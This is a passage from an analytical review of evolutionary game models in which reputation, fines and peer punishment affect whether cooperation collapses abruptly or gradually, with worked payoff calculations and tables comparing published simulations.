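Suppose a community uses stern judging, and Dan wrongly believes that Eve has refused to help someone good. When Frank helps Eve, everyone else approves, but Dan now thinks badly of Frank as well. When Dan later refuses to help Frank, the others think badly of Dan because they still respect Frank. Dan's one mistake has led to disagreements about Eve, Frank and Dan himself, even though everyone follows the same rule.

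*Indirect reciprocity with private, noisy, and incomplete information* (Hilbe, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) simulated communities in which people judge others for themselves and sometimes misperceive what others do. Most of the "leading eight" social norms failed to evolve, and those that did could not sustain full cooperation. *Tolerant indirect reciprocity can boost social welfare through solidarity with unconditional cooperators* (Okada, Sasaki and Nakai, 2017) also found that private judgments made cooperation unstable under rules that maintained it when judgments were public.

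Private judgments also change which rules work best. According to *The evolution of moral rules in a model of indirect reciprocity*, a stable rule must then approve of helping someone with a bad reputation, because otherwise cooperators lose their own good reputation whenever people disagree about the recipient. Only four of the leading eight meet this requirement, the same four that unconditional cooperators can invade in Peña and colleagues' stag hunts.

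Finer scores repair some of the damage. In *Quantitative assessment can stabilize indirect reciprocity under imperfect information* (Schmid, Ekbatani and colleagues, 2023), players keep a private score for everyone else, for example from −5 to 5, and treat anyone at zero or above as good. A single misperception moves a score by only one point, so it seldom makes a good player count as bad. With these scores, four of the leading eight kept cooperation well above 75 per cent even when observers misread 10 per cent of acts. Long scores have a drawback in Zhang and colleagues' model, where new cooperators have to wait for their reputations to improve.

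Findings also differ somewhat on how much missing information matters. In *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity*, reputations and help both vary by degrees, and a low q mainly changes how quickly the population settles. Cooperation needs a higher ratio of benefit to cost when reputations respond weakly to behaviour or help responds weakly to reputations. The analysis covers small departures from a cooperative state, so it doesn't show that rare discriminators could spread with little information.

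Public goods games add a difficulty because a player cannot withhold a contribution from one member of a group without withholding it from all. In *Indirect reciprocity in the public goods game with collective reputations* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2025), players judged the group as a whole and called it good if enough of its members were good. Groups had 10 players, and observers misread 5 per cent of acts. When the standard was strict, requiring 90 per cent of members to be good, players using four of the leading eight strategies regarded more than 70 per cent of defectors as good. Hardly any group met that standard, so defecting usually counted as justified. A moderate standard was best for cooperation.

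### When reputation itself divides a population

Reputation can make cooperation collapse even when neither c/b nor the flow of information changes. Gross and De Dreu (2019), in *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, simulated players who ask others for their opinion of a partner before deciding whether to cooperate. Friend-focused agents listen only to friends. Heider agents, named after the psychologist Fritz Heider, also listen to enemies and conclude the opposite of what those enemies say, so an enemy's enemy becomes a friend.

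A population of only Heider agents split into two hostile camps 93 per cent of the time and otherwise formed a single group. Friend-focused agents formed many small communities that cooperated internally but not with each other. A few Heider agents among them connected these communities and raised cooperation.

Gross and De Dreu then added defectors and let strategies spread by payoff, with b = 4 and c = 1. Cooperation was highest when most players were friend-focused and a minority were Heider agents. But Heider agents kept spreading until they polarised the population, and then defectors invaded. As cooperation collapsed, the groups dissolved. Small friend-focused communities later formed again, and the cycle restarted.

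Defectors get in because Heider agents cannot reliably shun someone whom both their friends and their enemies dislike. Suppose an agent has 50 friends and 50 enemies who all dislike a certain defector equally. The friends' opinions count as 50 points against the defector and the enemies' as 50 points in favour, so they cancel out. A friend-focused agent would count only the 50 points against.

Heider agents alone lost to defectors, while friend-focused agents alone survived but cooperated little across the whole population. A related study, *Cooperation and social organization depend on weighing private and public reputations*, found that populations can polarise even when nobody makes mistakes or spreads false gossip. In its model, players could keep cooperation high and stable by following their own opinion or their friends' opinion, and cooperating even when the two differed.

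In Gross and De Dreu's simulations, average cooperation rose when agents could remember more opinions, but the cycles also became more frequent, increasing from 6 per 1,000 generations with a small memory to 24 with a large one.

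## Whether the collapse is a true jump

Researchers cannot use a graph of average cooperation against w to tell these accounts apart, because a steep continuous decline and a blurred jump can look alike. The accounts differ more clearly in what should happen when researchers change the population size, the starting share of cooperators or the direction in which w moves.

### Tests that separate the accounts

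| Test | Fixed reward for reputation | Dying clusters | Critical mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finer steps in w | The jump remains | Smaller and smaller shares of cooperators appear | The jump remains |
| Larger populations | The jump gets sharper | The smallest surviving share keeps falling | The smallest surviving share levels off |
| Starting with 20 or 80 per cent cooperators | Same outcome | Same outcome | Different outcomes over a range of w |
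| Raising w, then lowering it | Same threshold both ways | Same path both ways | Cooperation returns at a lower w |
| Comparing separate runs near the threshold | Full cooperation or full defection | Similar shares in every run | Two distinct groups of outcomes |

If reputation works through how others treat a player, the results should look like those for a critical mass, because discriminators need one. Raising and lowering w is informative only if a few cooperators always remain in the population.

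Runs can end in two groups, full cooperation and full defection, even without a critical mass. With a fixed reward and 3,600 players, this can happen when w is within about 0.001 of the threshold, because neither strategy has much of an advantage there. In a population ten times larger, that range should be ten times narrower. With a critical mass, low and high initial levels of cooperation should keep leading to different outcomes over much the same range of w, however large the population.

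Population size also affects where the collapse appears. On a small grid, the measured threshold differs from the one an infinite grid would have. For a jump, the difference should shrink in proportion to the number of players, a rule that *Discontinuous transitions can survive to quenched disorder in a 2-dimensional nonequilibrium system* (2019) used to identify jumps in a two-dimensional model. For directed percolation, the standard exponents imply a slower approach:

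| Side of the grid | Remaining error if the transition is a jump | Remaining error for directed percolation |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 100% | 100% |
| 120 | 25% | 39% |
| 240 | 6% | 15% |
| 480 | 2% | 6% |

Two grid sizes would hardly be enough to tell these patterns apart, but four might be.

### What an average can hide

Average cooperation across many runs can rise smoothly with the multiplier even when individual runs end at very different levels. In the game with pairs and triples that Rao and Huang studied, runs with increasing returns split between the two extremes when triples were placed at random, but ended at many different levels when triples formed closed triangles. With closed triangles, average cooperation rose smoothly, much as it did with diminishing returns, where most runs ended at similar intermediate levels.

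Two runs can also end with the same number of cooperators but in different places. Rao and Huang therefore compared 10,000 pairs of final states, counting the players who had the same strategy in both. If half the players cooperate in each run and the two states are unrelated, about half the players should match by chance. Most pairs matched either closely or hardly at all when triples were placed randomly, but the share of matching players varied widely with closed triangles, so those runs had settled into many different arrangements.

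The researchers then tested whether the closed triangles were responsible. When they moved 5 per cent of the triples to random places, the runs still ended in many different states, but at 20 per cent two main groups reappeared.

They also tried placing the first cooperators where many triples overlapped. On the network with closed triangles, these cooperators survived much more often than those in places with few triples, but they rarely took over the population. Public goods groups on a square grid also overlap heavily, so a critical mass in a reputation model could produce many local outcomes there instead of two clear ones.

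### What the grid of 3,600 players shows

Zhang and colleagues used one grid size, started every run with about half the players cooperating, and reported the average of 20 runs. They did not raise and lower w within a run or show how the final states varied. Their graph therefore fits all three explanations that could apply without fines. Listing the 20 final shares behind each point would help distinguish them, because a population where both strategies coexist should end with similar shares in each run.

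The payoffs offer another clue. *Generic finite size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions into absorbing states* (2015) suggests that a jump into an absorbing state may require something that stops small islands of that state from forming. Here, those islands would be patches of defectors among cooperators. With a multiplier of 2.5 and a full reputation gap of 1, the payoffs on a square grid are:

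| Patch of defectors | Defector's payoff | Neighbouring cooperator's payoff | Defector is fitter when w is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| One defector | 10 | 6.5 | 0.22 |
| Two side by side, compared at one end | 9 | 6 | 0.25 |
| Block of four | 7 | 5 | 0.33 |
| Large patch with a straight edge | 3.5 | 4 | Never |

Near w = 0.36, small patches of defectors therefore tend to grow, while large ones tend to shrink along straight edges. This helps small patches form, which favours a mixture of many such patches and, with it, a continuous transition.

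Below w = 0.36, defectors disappeared from the simulations even though a lone defector can be fitter than its neighbours. Something similar happens in the prisoner's dilemma on a grid, where small groups of defectors wander and die out by chance. The payoffs make a continuous transition more likely, but they don't rule out a jump because they don't explain why cooperators vanish so soon after defectors begin to survive.

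### A better game for reputable players

A critical mass is more plausible in Yue and colleagues' model, where two players with above-average reputations play a better game than two players without them. A mixed pair plays the better game with probability p. The simulations had 2,500 players, each with 4 partners on a square grid or an average of 10 in a small-world network.

The poorer game is a donation game with a cost of 1 and, in the main runs, a benefit of 1.1, so two cooperators earn only 0.1 each. In the better game, two cooperators each earn the average of their reputations minus the cost of 1. A defector who exploits a cooperator earns half its own reputation. For two players with the highest reputation of 2, the better game gives the following payoffs:

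| | Co-player cooperates | Co-player defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 1 | −1 |
| Player defects | 1 | 0 |

Against a cooperator, cooperating and defecting give the same payoff. Yue and colleagues write that two cooperators share the cost, but their payoff formula subtracts the full cost from each. If each bore only half the cost, mutual cooperation would earn 1.5 each, and the game would be a coordination game like the stag hunt. A player would then do better by cooperating with any cooperator whose reputation was above 1 and defecting against a defector.

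Even if cooperators pay the full cost, reputation can create a critical mass over time. A defector gradually loses its reputation, and once its reputation reaches 0, it earns nothing from the better game. Cooperators keep their high reputations and earn more as they meet more of one another.

Yue and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed at a higher w when p was higher. The collapse points of about w = 0.4 on the grid and w = 0.25 on the small-world network therefore probably apply when p is low. In separate runs with p = 0.9, average reputation on the small-world network fell sharply only between w = 0.7 and w = 0.8. On the grid, cooperators still spread widely at p = 0.9 when w was 0.5 or 0.6 (the text and the caption give different values), even when the benefit in the poorer game had risen to 2.

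A rough calculation for a well-mixed population explains the shift. Suppose reputations have had time to settle, so that every cooperator has a score of 2 and every defector a score of 0. Let x be the share of cooperators. The average payoffs per partner are then:

- for a cooperator, 2x − 1
- for a defector, 1.1(1 − p)x

A higher p lowers the defector's payoff because it earns 1.1 from a cooperator in the poorer game but nothing in the better one. Adding the reputation gap of 2 to fitness gives the critical mass that cooperators need when everyone has 10 partners:

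| w | p = 0 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 22% | 14% | 11% |
| 0.25 | 44% | 28% | 21% |
| 0.3 | 59% | 37% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 89% | 55% | 42% |
| 0.75 | No share is enough | 64% | 49% |

A population that starts with 50 per cent cooperators should therefore collapse near w = 0.27 when p = 0, near 0.42 when p = 0.5, and near 0.78 when p = 0.9. The first and last values are close to the simulated ones for the small-world network. If cooperators shared the cost, the same calculation would predict no collapse at p = 0.9. The simulations therefore seem to have used the payoff formula as printed.

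The agreement may be partly luck, because the calculation ignores clusters and the time that reputations take to settle. It predicts that, at w = 0.5 and p = 0.9, cooperation will die out on a well-mixed network that starts with 20 per cent cooperators and take over on one that starts with 80 per cent.

Yue and colleagues did not test this. They gave players three different distributions of starting reputations and found little effect on the final level of cooperation, but every run began with about half the players cooperating. Scores based on players' actions soon replace the starting reputations, so varying them is a weak test of whether cooperators need a critical mass.

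### Four partners or ten

Yue and colleagues attribute the earlier and sharper collapse on the small-world network to its structure. They argue that long-distance links let strategies spread faster, while the grid shelters local groups of cooperators. But players on the small-world network also had two and a half times as many partners as those on the grid, which could also explain the difference.

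Each additional partner adds to a player's payoff, while reputation still cannot exceed 2. In the poorer game, the free-riding gain is 1 per partner, so it adds up to 4 with four partners and 10 with ten. If everyone played only this game in a well-mixed population with a full reputation gap, the threshold w* would be:

- with 4 partners, 2/(2 + 4) = 1/3
- with 10 partners, 2/(2 + 10) = 1/6

The threshold halves without any change in how the links are arranged. With the better game included at p = 0 and equal numbers of cooperators and defectors at the start, the thresholds are 0.48 and 0.27. The simulated values were about 0.4 and 0.25, so the number of partners may explain much of the difference between the two thresholds.

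Network structure probably still matters, especially for how sharply cooperation changes. *Evolutionary Dynamics Based on Reputation in Networked Populations with Game Transitions* (Yuji Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2025) compared a grid with a small-world network, both with an average of four partners. Cooperation changed more sharply with the weight on reputation in the small-world network, although the benefits of cooperation also differed slightly between the two.

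In *Performance appraisal promotes cooperation in spatial public goods games*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) also found a difference between networks. In their game, groups divided part of the common pool according to how neighbours rated each member. When groups shared 90 per cent of the pool equally and only 10 per cent by rating, cooperators survived on the grid but died out on a small-world network.

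Yue and colleagues could separate the two effects by giving both networks the same number of partners, or by dividing each player's payoff by the number of games it plays. If the threshold on the small-world network then rose to about 0.4 but the fall remained steeper, the number of partners would explain the lower threshold and the long-distance links would explain the steeper fall.

### Other ways of combining payoff and reputation

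The threshold w* depends on adding payoff and reputation together before players compare themselves. In the model by Yuji Zhang and colleagues, players instead compare payoffs and reputations separately. Each comparison gives a probability of copying, and the player uses a weighted average of the two.

This limits the effect of a very large payoff. Suppose a neighbour has a far higher payoff than a player but a far worse reputation. At w = 0.6, the player copies the neighbour about 60 per cent of the time, however large the payoff difference. If payoff and reputation were added together, a large enough payoff difference would make copying almost certain.

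This model also defines reputation differently, scoring a player by how many of its neighbours cooperate rather than by what the player does. A defector surrounded by cooperators can therefore have an excellent reputation, and cooperators benefit only if they form clusters. In a well-mixed population, the two strategies would have the same average reputation.

In Yuji Zhang and colleagues' simulations with 1,600 players, cooperation rose steadily as reputation received more weight. They did not report a sudden collapse as w increased. The difference in value between the two games players could enter had a much stronger effect on cooperation.

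They did, however, record how individual runs ended. With w at 0.8 and benefits of 2.5 in the better game and 1.1 in the poorer one, 938 of 1,000 runs on the grid ended in full cooperation and 62 in full defection. The average cooperation of 93.8 per cent would not have shown that every run ended at one extreme or the other. Raising the larger benefit to 2.8 reduced the number of runs ending in full defection to 2.

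These outcomes could reflect a critical mass, but cooperators may also have died out by chance before they could form clusters. If chance was responsible, failures should become rarer in larger populations. Yuji Zhang and colleagues varied the population from 900 to 3,600 players and found little change in average cooperation. But they used conditions where cooperation was already steady, and a test for a jump has to compare population sizes under conditions close to the threshold.

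In *An evolutionary game with reputation-based imitation-mutation dynamics*, Feng, Han and colleagues (2024) multiply payoff by reputation instead of adding the two, so the model has no payoff weight to raise. A player with no reputation has zero fitness, however much it earns. Having more partners doesn't shift the balance towards payoff, because reputation multiplies the total payoff.

Multiplying payoff by reputation also means that a good reputation lowers fitness when the payoff is negative. In their prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator earns 1 from another cooperator and loses up to 1 to a defector. Suppose the loss is 0.5 and a cooperator has one cooperating neighbour and three defecting ones. It earns 1 − 1.5 = −0.5, and a reputation of 2 lowers its fitness to −1. Its good reputation therefore makes others less likely to copy it.

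This may help explain why faster changes in reputation helped cooperation when the temptation to defect was low but harmed it when the temptation was high. Feng and colleagues themselves attribute the harm mainly to how quickly players lose their reputations.

In their runs without random changes of strategy, high temptation eliminated cooperators on every network. On grids and small-world networks, cooperators and defectors coexisted at intermediate levels of temptation. On networks with a few highly connected hubs, the population switched sharply from cooperation to defection.

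### Why random exploration smooths the collapse

Feng and colleagues also let players change strategy at random, which removes the absorbing states. When 20 per cent of updates were random, cooperators survived at every level of temptation and on all three kinds of network.

Random choices account for some of this survival. If players chose at random in a fifth of updates and otherwise always copied defectors, about 11 per cent of a well-mixed population would still be cooperating at any time. Feng and colleagues found more cooperation than random changes alone would produce, so copying and clustering still helped. But as they raised the rate of random changes to 40 per cent, cooperation approached 50 per cent whatever the temptation, and reputation had little effect.

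Exploration matters most near the threshold. Copying has little direction there because the two strategies are almost equally fit, so even rare random changes can pull the population towards an even split. The following table shows this for a well-mixed population with a fixed reward for reputation, using r = 3, κ = 0.5 and a constant reputation gap of 1:

| w | No exploration | 1% of updates random | 10% of updates random |
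|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 100% | 99% | 87% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 95% | 69% |
| 0.33 | 100% | 71% | 52% |
| 0.35 | 0% | 9% | 39% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 2% | 21% |

The vertical drop at w = 0.333 becomes a steep slope at 1 per cent exploration and a gentle one at 10 per cent. The effect could be larger in a full simulation, because players who keep changing strategy also narrow the reputation gap.

Exploration also smooths the end of a continuous decline. *Finite-size scaling of directed percolation in the steady state* (Janssen, Lübeck and Stenull, 2007) studies directed percolation with a constant outside source that keeps restarting activity, much as exploration keeps reintroducing cooperators. In two dimensions, the standard exponents imply that activity at the threshold grows roughly as the source's strength to the power of 0.27. Making exploration 100 times rarer would therefore reduce the share of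 cooperators at the threshold by a factor of only about 3.4. Finding the true threshold requires repeating the simulation with less and less exploration.

A jump that comes from a critical mass is harder to smooth out. It can still occur after the absorbing state is removed, and *Finite-size scaling for discontinuous nonequilibrium phase transitions* (2018) extends the population-size test to systems without absorbing states.

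In the invented example where the reputation gap rises with cooperation, two outcomes are stable at w = 0.22 and κ = 0.5 when 1 per cent of updates are random changes of strategy. One has about 3 per cent cooperators and the other about 98 per cent. Copying quickly removes the few players who try the rarer strategy, so they seldom reach the critical mass. Once random changes exceed about 9 per cent of updates, the population has only one stable outcome at any value of w.

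Random changes can also harm cooperation directly by putting defectors inside clusters of cooperators. Yuji Zhang and colleagues found that cooperation collapsed when exploration was fairly common and led to defection more often than to cooperation. Cooperation remained high when exploration was rare or led to cooperation more often.

### When players learn instead of copying

In some recent models, players learn from their own experience through Q-learning. Each player keeps estimates of the rewards from cooperating and from defecting in each situation, including likely future rewards. The player usually chooses the action with the higher estimate and occasionally tries one at random.

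Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest evidence of a jump in a simulation with reputation in *Emergence of cooperation*. They placed 10,000 learners on a square grid and raised the temptation to defect, b, which is also what a cooperator loses to a defector. Everyone could end up cooperating at b = 0.42 or below, but above that, cooperation collapsed abruptly into defection. At b = 0.47, some runs ended with almost no cooperation and others with about 80 per cent. The learners chose at random about 1 per cent of the time, so the two outcomes are not simply absorbing states.

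In this model, reputation determines how much a player cares about its neighbours' average payoff compared with its own. The player considers mainly its own payoff if its neighbours have poor reputations, and gives more weight to theirs if they have good ones.

This creates a feedback that could produce a critical mass. Let R be the average reputation of a player's neighbours, on a scale from 0 to 1. Cooperating lowers the player's own average payoff by b and raises its neighbours' average payoff by (1 + b)/4. Cooperation therefore improves the player's reward when

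R(1 + b)/4 > (1 − R)b

or, after rearranging, when R is above 4b/(1 + 5b). At b = 0.47, this threshold is 0.56. If cooperators have a reputation of 1 and defectors 0, at least three of a player's four neighbours must cooperate before cooperating pays. Below b = 1/3, two are enough. Clusters of cooperators can thus sustain themselves, while isolated cooperators usually cannot.

The evidence for hysteresis is weaker. Zhao and colleagues found that cooperation followed different paths as b rose and fell, but only in an approximate calculation that tracks pairs of neighbours. Similar approximations wrongly predict a jump in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma on a grid. They did not raise and then lower b in their simulations or compare grids of different sizes.

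The length of a run also matters. Near the transition, cooperation first fell almost to zero and then sometimes recovered. In one example at b = 0.47, clusters of cooperators were still growing after tens of millions of steps, while in another nearly everyone had defected by step 100,000. Because exploration never stops, some populations that seem to have settled on defection might recover if the simulation ran longer. If so, the split of final states into two groups could partly reflect differences in how long recovery takes.

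Raising b also differs from raising w. *Shaping the learning signal in a combined Q-learning rule* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2026) varies something much closer to w. Its players learn from a weighted sum of payoff and reputation, each scaled from 0 to 1. Cooperation generally rose with the weight on reputation, and the paper does not report a sudden collapse as payoff gained weight.

Putting payoff on the same scale as reputation makes a large difference. Du and colleagues divide each player's payoff by the most a defector could earn from all its neighbours, so that payoff would not count for more just because a player has more partners. When the temptation payoff is 1.05 and all four neighbours cooperate, defecting adds less than 0.05 to the scaled payoff, while a full reputation gap is worth 1.

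But learners gain the full benefit of that gap slowly, because one act changes a player's reputation by only 1 point out of 100. Reputation did little to promote cooperation when players hardly learned from new experience or gave distant rewards almost as much weight as immediate ones. Du and colleagues found less regular borders between cooperators and defectors than in models where players copy one another. A gradual change under Q-learning therefore does not show that the change must be gradual when players imitate.

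### The tests that are still missing

Each of these studies leaves out tests that could reveal a jump:

| Study | What changed | Compared sizes near the threshold | Started with few and with many cooperators near the threshold | Raised and lowered the parameter in simulations | Showed separate final states |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gui Zhang and colleagues | w | No | No | No | No |
| Yue and colleagues | w and p | No | No | No | No |
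| Feng and colleagues | Temptation and exploration | No | No | No | No |
| Yuji Zhang and colleagues | w and the value of the games | No | No | No | Yes, at w = 0.8 |
| Du and colleagues | w and temptation | No | No | No | No |
| Zhao and colleagues | Temptation | No | No | No | Yes |

A small set of runs can also miss defection entirely. If 6.2 per cent of runs end in defection, as in Yuji Zhang and colleagues' example, there is a 28 per cent chance that 20 runs will include none that do. With 100 runs, that chance falls to about 0.2 per cent.

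## Whether punishment and reputation thresholds prevent the collapse

Cooperation collapsed most sharply in runs without penalties for defectors. Zhang and colleagues also simulated an outside institution that fines defectors, but only in groups whose average reputation is below a threshold R0. They call this tolerant punishment because defectors in groups with better reputations are not fined. In their example, a residents' group with a long record of volunteering can overlook a member who contributes slightly less than expected.

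A defector loses z in each group where the fine applies, or up to 5z over its five groups.

### What the fines achieved

Fines did not change the weight at which full cooperation ended, about w = 0.36. But with reputation thresholds of 4, 8, 12 and 16, some cooperators survived beyond that weight, and more survived at higher thresholds. Zhang and colleagues do not give the size of the fine for these runs.

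At w = 0.5 and without a fine, cooperators needed a multiplier r of at least 2.8 to survive. With R0 = 1, a fine of 0.25 lowered this minimum to 2.1, and a fine of 0.5 lowered it to 1.1. (These values follow the text, since the figure caption has them in reverse order.) With a fine of 0.75, some cooperators survived even at r = 1. With R0 = 4, any of the three fines kept some cooperators alive at the lowest multipliers.

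At r = 1, a group gets back exactly what its members contribute, so universal cooperation gives no one a net gain. Cooperation can still survive at this value, which shows that fines can sustain contributions whether or not those contributions are worth making.

In snapshots of the grid at r = 2.5 with a small fine of 0.2, everyone ended up defecting when there was no threshold. With a threshold R0 of 4 or 12, cooperators had formed stable clusters after about 100 steps and made up most of the population after 10,000, though some defectors remained. With R0 = 16, cooperators replaced the defectors completely.

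### Why the threshold matters only through the fine

Zhang and colleagues write that players above the threshold have higher fitness and those below it lower fitness, because the threshold, R0, also appears in their fitness formula. The reputation part of fitness is (R − R0)/20, where R is the player's score. But R0 is the same for everybody, so it cancels out when two players compare fitness. For players with scores of 20 and 10, the reputation terms are 0.2 and −0.3 at R0 = 16, and 1 and 0.5 at R0 = 0, so the difference is 0.5 in both cases.

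The threshold can therefore affect who gets copied only by switching fines on and off. In the runs without fines, cooperators needed a multiplier of 2.8 whether R0 was 1 or 4. In this model, a community that raised its standard for a good reputation without adding a penalty would see no change.

### How far a fine can move the collapse

In a well-mixed population, the effect of a fine that applies in all five groups is simple to work out. It reduces the free-riding gain from 5 − r to 5 − r − 5z. If cooperators have the full reputation gap of 1, the two strategies are equally fit at

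w* = 1/(6 − r − 5z)

With r = 2.5, the threshold moves as follows:

| Fine z | Free-riding gain after fines | Threshold w* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | 0.286 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.333 |
| 0.2 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.667 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Once the fine z exceeds 1 − r/5, a defector earns less than a cooperator even before reputation counts, so cooperation does not collapse at any value of w. The fine must exceed 0.5 at r = 2.5 but only 0.2 at r = 4, because contributors to a more productive pool get more of their own money back.

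A smaller fine leaves the collapse as abrupt as before, because the free-riding gain still does not depend on how many people cooperate.

At w = 0.5, the formula requires r to be at least 4 − 5z, which can be compared with the simulations at R0 = 1:

| Fine z | Multiplier needed in a well-mixed population | Multiplier needed on the grid, R0 = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 2.8 |
| 0.25 | 2.75 | 2.1 |
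| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.1 |
| 0.75 | Below 1 | 1 or less |

Clusters help cooperators in every row, but the grid's advantage over the formula shrinks from 1.2 to 0.4 as the fine rises, probably partly because a threshold of 1 switches the fine off very early. If the other four members of a group have scores of zero, one member with a score of 5 raises the average to 1, and the defectors in that group stop paying. A new cooperator earns that score in only five rounds. At R0 = 4, the same cooperator would need twenty rounds to raise the average to the threshold, which may be why the higher threshold protected cooperators so much better.

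### Fines that stop when reputations recover

A fine that depends on the group's reputation is strongest when cooperators are rare. As cooperators spread, more groups rise above the reputation threshold and defecting becomes safer. With a critical mass, by contrast, cooperators do better as they become more common.

Suppose every cooperator in a well-mixed population has the maximum score of 20 and every defector has 0. If a share x of players cooperates, the average score is 20x, which reaches the threshold when x = R0/20. Suppose also that w is high enough for defectors to win without fines but low enough for cooperators to win with them. Cooperators then lose ground when their share is above R0/20 and gain ground when it is below, so their share settles near that value. For R0 = 12, that would be about 60 per cent.

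This is only a rough guide, because groups are small and differ by chance. The share of cooperators also depends on w, and it lies above R0/20 when w is just past 0.286 and below it as w approaches 0.4. In a group of five, a cooperator adds 4 points to the average, so a threshold of 12 means that fines apply when no more than two members cooperate. The next table takes this into account, with r = 2.5 and a fine of 0.2:

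| w | R0 = 4 | R0 = 8 | R0 = 12 | R0 = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 36% | 61% | 81% | 96% |
| 0.35 | 10% | 31% | 53% | 77% |
| 0.39 | 2% | 11% | 27% | 50% |
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Without fines, the whole population would switch to defection at w = 0.286. The same small fine, applied selectively, spreads the decline in cooperation over the range from 0.286 to 0.4. The decline is continuous in every column, but with R0 = 16 half the population still cooperates at 0.39, so the drop between 0.39 and 0.4 would look like a jump on a coarse graph.

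Full cooperation ends at the same weight as before, because the institution fines defectors only after defection is established. A lone defector with a score of 0 among four cooperators leaves the group's average at 16, which is not below any of the thresholds.

### Where the estimate fails

Cooperators do much better on the simulated grid than in a well-mixed population. At w = 0.5 and r = 2.5, a fine of 0.2 is too small to save any cooperators in a well-mixed population, even if it applies everywhere. On the grid, cooperators dominated when R0 was 4 or 12 and took over completely when R0 was 16, although the rough estimate R0/20 would allow at most 80 per cent cooperators at that value.

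Clusters explain part of the difference, and so does the position of the defectors. The table below counts how many of a defector's five groups would be subject to fines, again with scores of 20 for all cooperators and 0 for all defectors:

| Position of the defector | R0 = 4 | R0 = 8 | R0 = 12 | R0 = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone among cooperators | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In a pair | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
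| In a block of four | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| On the straight edge of a large patch | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Deep inside a patch | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

A high threshold penalises defectors while their patches are still small. At R0 = 16, two adjacent defectors are already penalised in two groups each, while at R0 = 4 even defectors on the edge of a large patch mostly escape the penalty.

Because players start with random scores, about 99 per cent of groups are initially below a threshold of R0 = 16, compared with 78 per cent for a threshold of 12 and under 1 per cent for a threshold of 4. A threshold of 16 therefore makes fines nearly universal at the start, when cooperators have not yet formed clusters and are most vulnerable.

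It is less clear why the last defectors disappeared, because a lone defector pays no fine and earns far more than its neighbours. But small groups of defectors can die out by chance, especially on a grid this small. Runs on larger grids would show whether the long-run outcome at R0 = 16 is full cooperation or a mixture with very few defectors.

### Who pays for the punishment

Zhang and colleagues' institution costs nothing to run. If everyone paid the same tax to support it, the tax would cancel out in comparisons between players, just as R0 does. But if only contributors paid, say t for each group, the threshold would fall to

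w* = 1/(6 − r − 5z + 5t)

With r = 2.5 and z = 0.2, a charge of 0.1 per group would lower w* from 0.4 to 0.333 and so cancel half of the fine's benefit.

In many models, players do the punishing themselves. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Punishment in bipartite societies*, give a formula for a well-mixed population in which every cooperator punishes every defector in its group. For groups of five, if each act of punishment costs the punisher k and the defector h, the critical mass of cooperators is

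(4k + 1 − r/5) / [4(k + h)]

With r = 2, k = 0.1 and h = 0.3, cooperation spreads only if at least 62.5 per cent of players already cooperate. If h is 0.05, no share is enough. With r = 4 and h = 0.8, the required share is 17 per cent.

The critical mass exists because, when cooperators are rare, each has many defectors to punish and few others to help. When cooperators are common, several punishers fine each defector, and each punisher has few defectors to fine. Peer punishment is therefore weakest when cooperators are rare, whereas fines tied to group reputation are strongest then.

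Adding a full reputation gap of 1 to these payoffs shows how peer punishment would change the collapse. With r = 2.5, k = 0.1 and h = 0.3, the critical mass rises with w:

| w | Critical mass |
|---|---|
| 0.18 or below | None needed |
| 0.3 | 27% |
| 0.5 | 44% |
| 0.67 | 50% |
| 1 | 56% |

With peer punishment, a population in which everyone cooperates and punishes can resist defectors at any w. A population that starts with half its players cooperating keeps cooperating until w reaches about 0.67, compared with 0.286 without punishment, and then collapses completely. Peer punishment makes established cooperation much safer, but it also introduces hysteresis.

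Sinan Feng and colleagues then divided the population into two subsets and let cooperators punish only defectors from the other subset. Cooperation could remain stable when the two subsets punished each other equally. When one subset punished less, defectors could exploit the less protected subset, and cooperation eventually declined throughout the population.

### Cooperators who leave the punishing to others

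So far we have assumed that every cooperator punishes defectors, which lowers the punisher's own payoff. A cooperator who contributes but never punishes avoids that loss and still benefits when others keep defectors in check. Researchers call such players second-order free-riders. In a well-mixed population they outcompete the punishers, and once the punishers are gone, defectors outcompete the remaining cooperators.

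Punishers can survive on a grid. Helbing, Szolnoki and colleagues (2010), in *Punish, but not too hard*, simulated defectors, ordinary cooperators and cooperators who punish, on grids of between 160,000 and 9 million players. Both kinds of cooperator first survived together in small clusters. They earned the same when no defectors were nearby, so random copying soon left each cluster with only one kind. The two kinds then competed with defectors separately. If the fine was high enough, clusters of punishers grew while clusters of ordinary cooperators shrank. *Evolutionary Establishment of Moral and Double Moral Standards through Spatial Interactions* likewise describes spatial structure as enough to solve second-order free-riding, without reputation or a right to opt out.

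At r = 3.8, cooperators and defectors coexist when there is no punishment. As Helbing and colleagues raised the fine, ordinary cooperators suddenly disappeared and punishers took their place. Defectors then declined continuously, and when punishing a defector cost little, the last of them vanished at a fine of about 0.326. Close to that point, their share followed the law for directed percolation. When r was low enough, the population instead jumped directly from all defectors to all punishers.

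Helbing and colleagues also tested hypocrites, defectors who punish other defectors. Raising the fine increased cooperation up to a point, then reduced it. The hypocrites also fined one another, so a very high fine drove them out and left ordinary defectors unpunished. When punishing cost 0.01, ordinary defectors reappeared at a fine of about 2.17, and the last hypocrites died out at 3.88, beyond which the population behaved as if there were no fine.

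### Paying for an institution in advance

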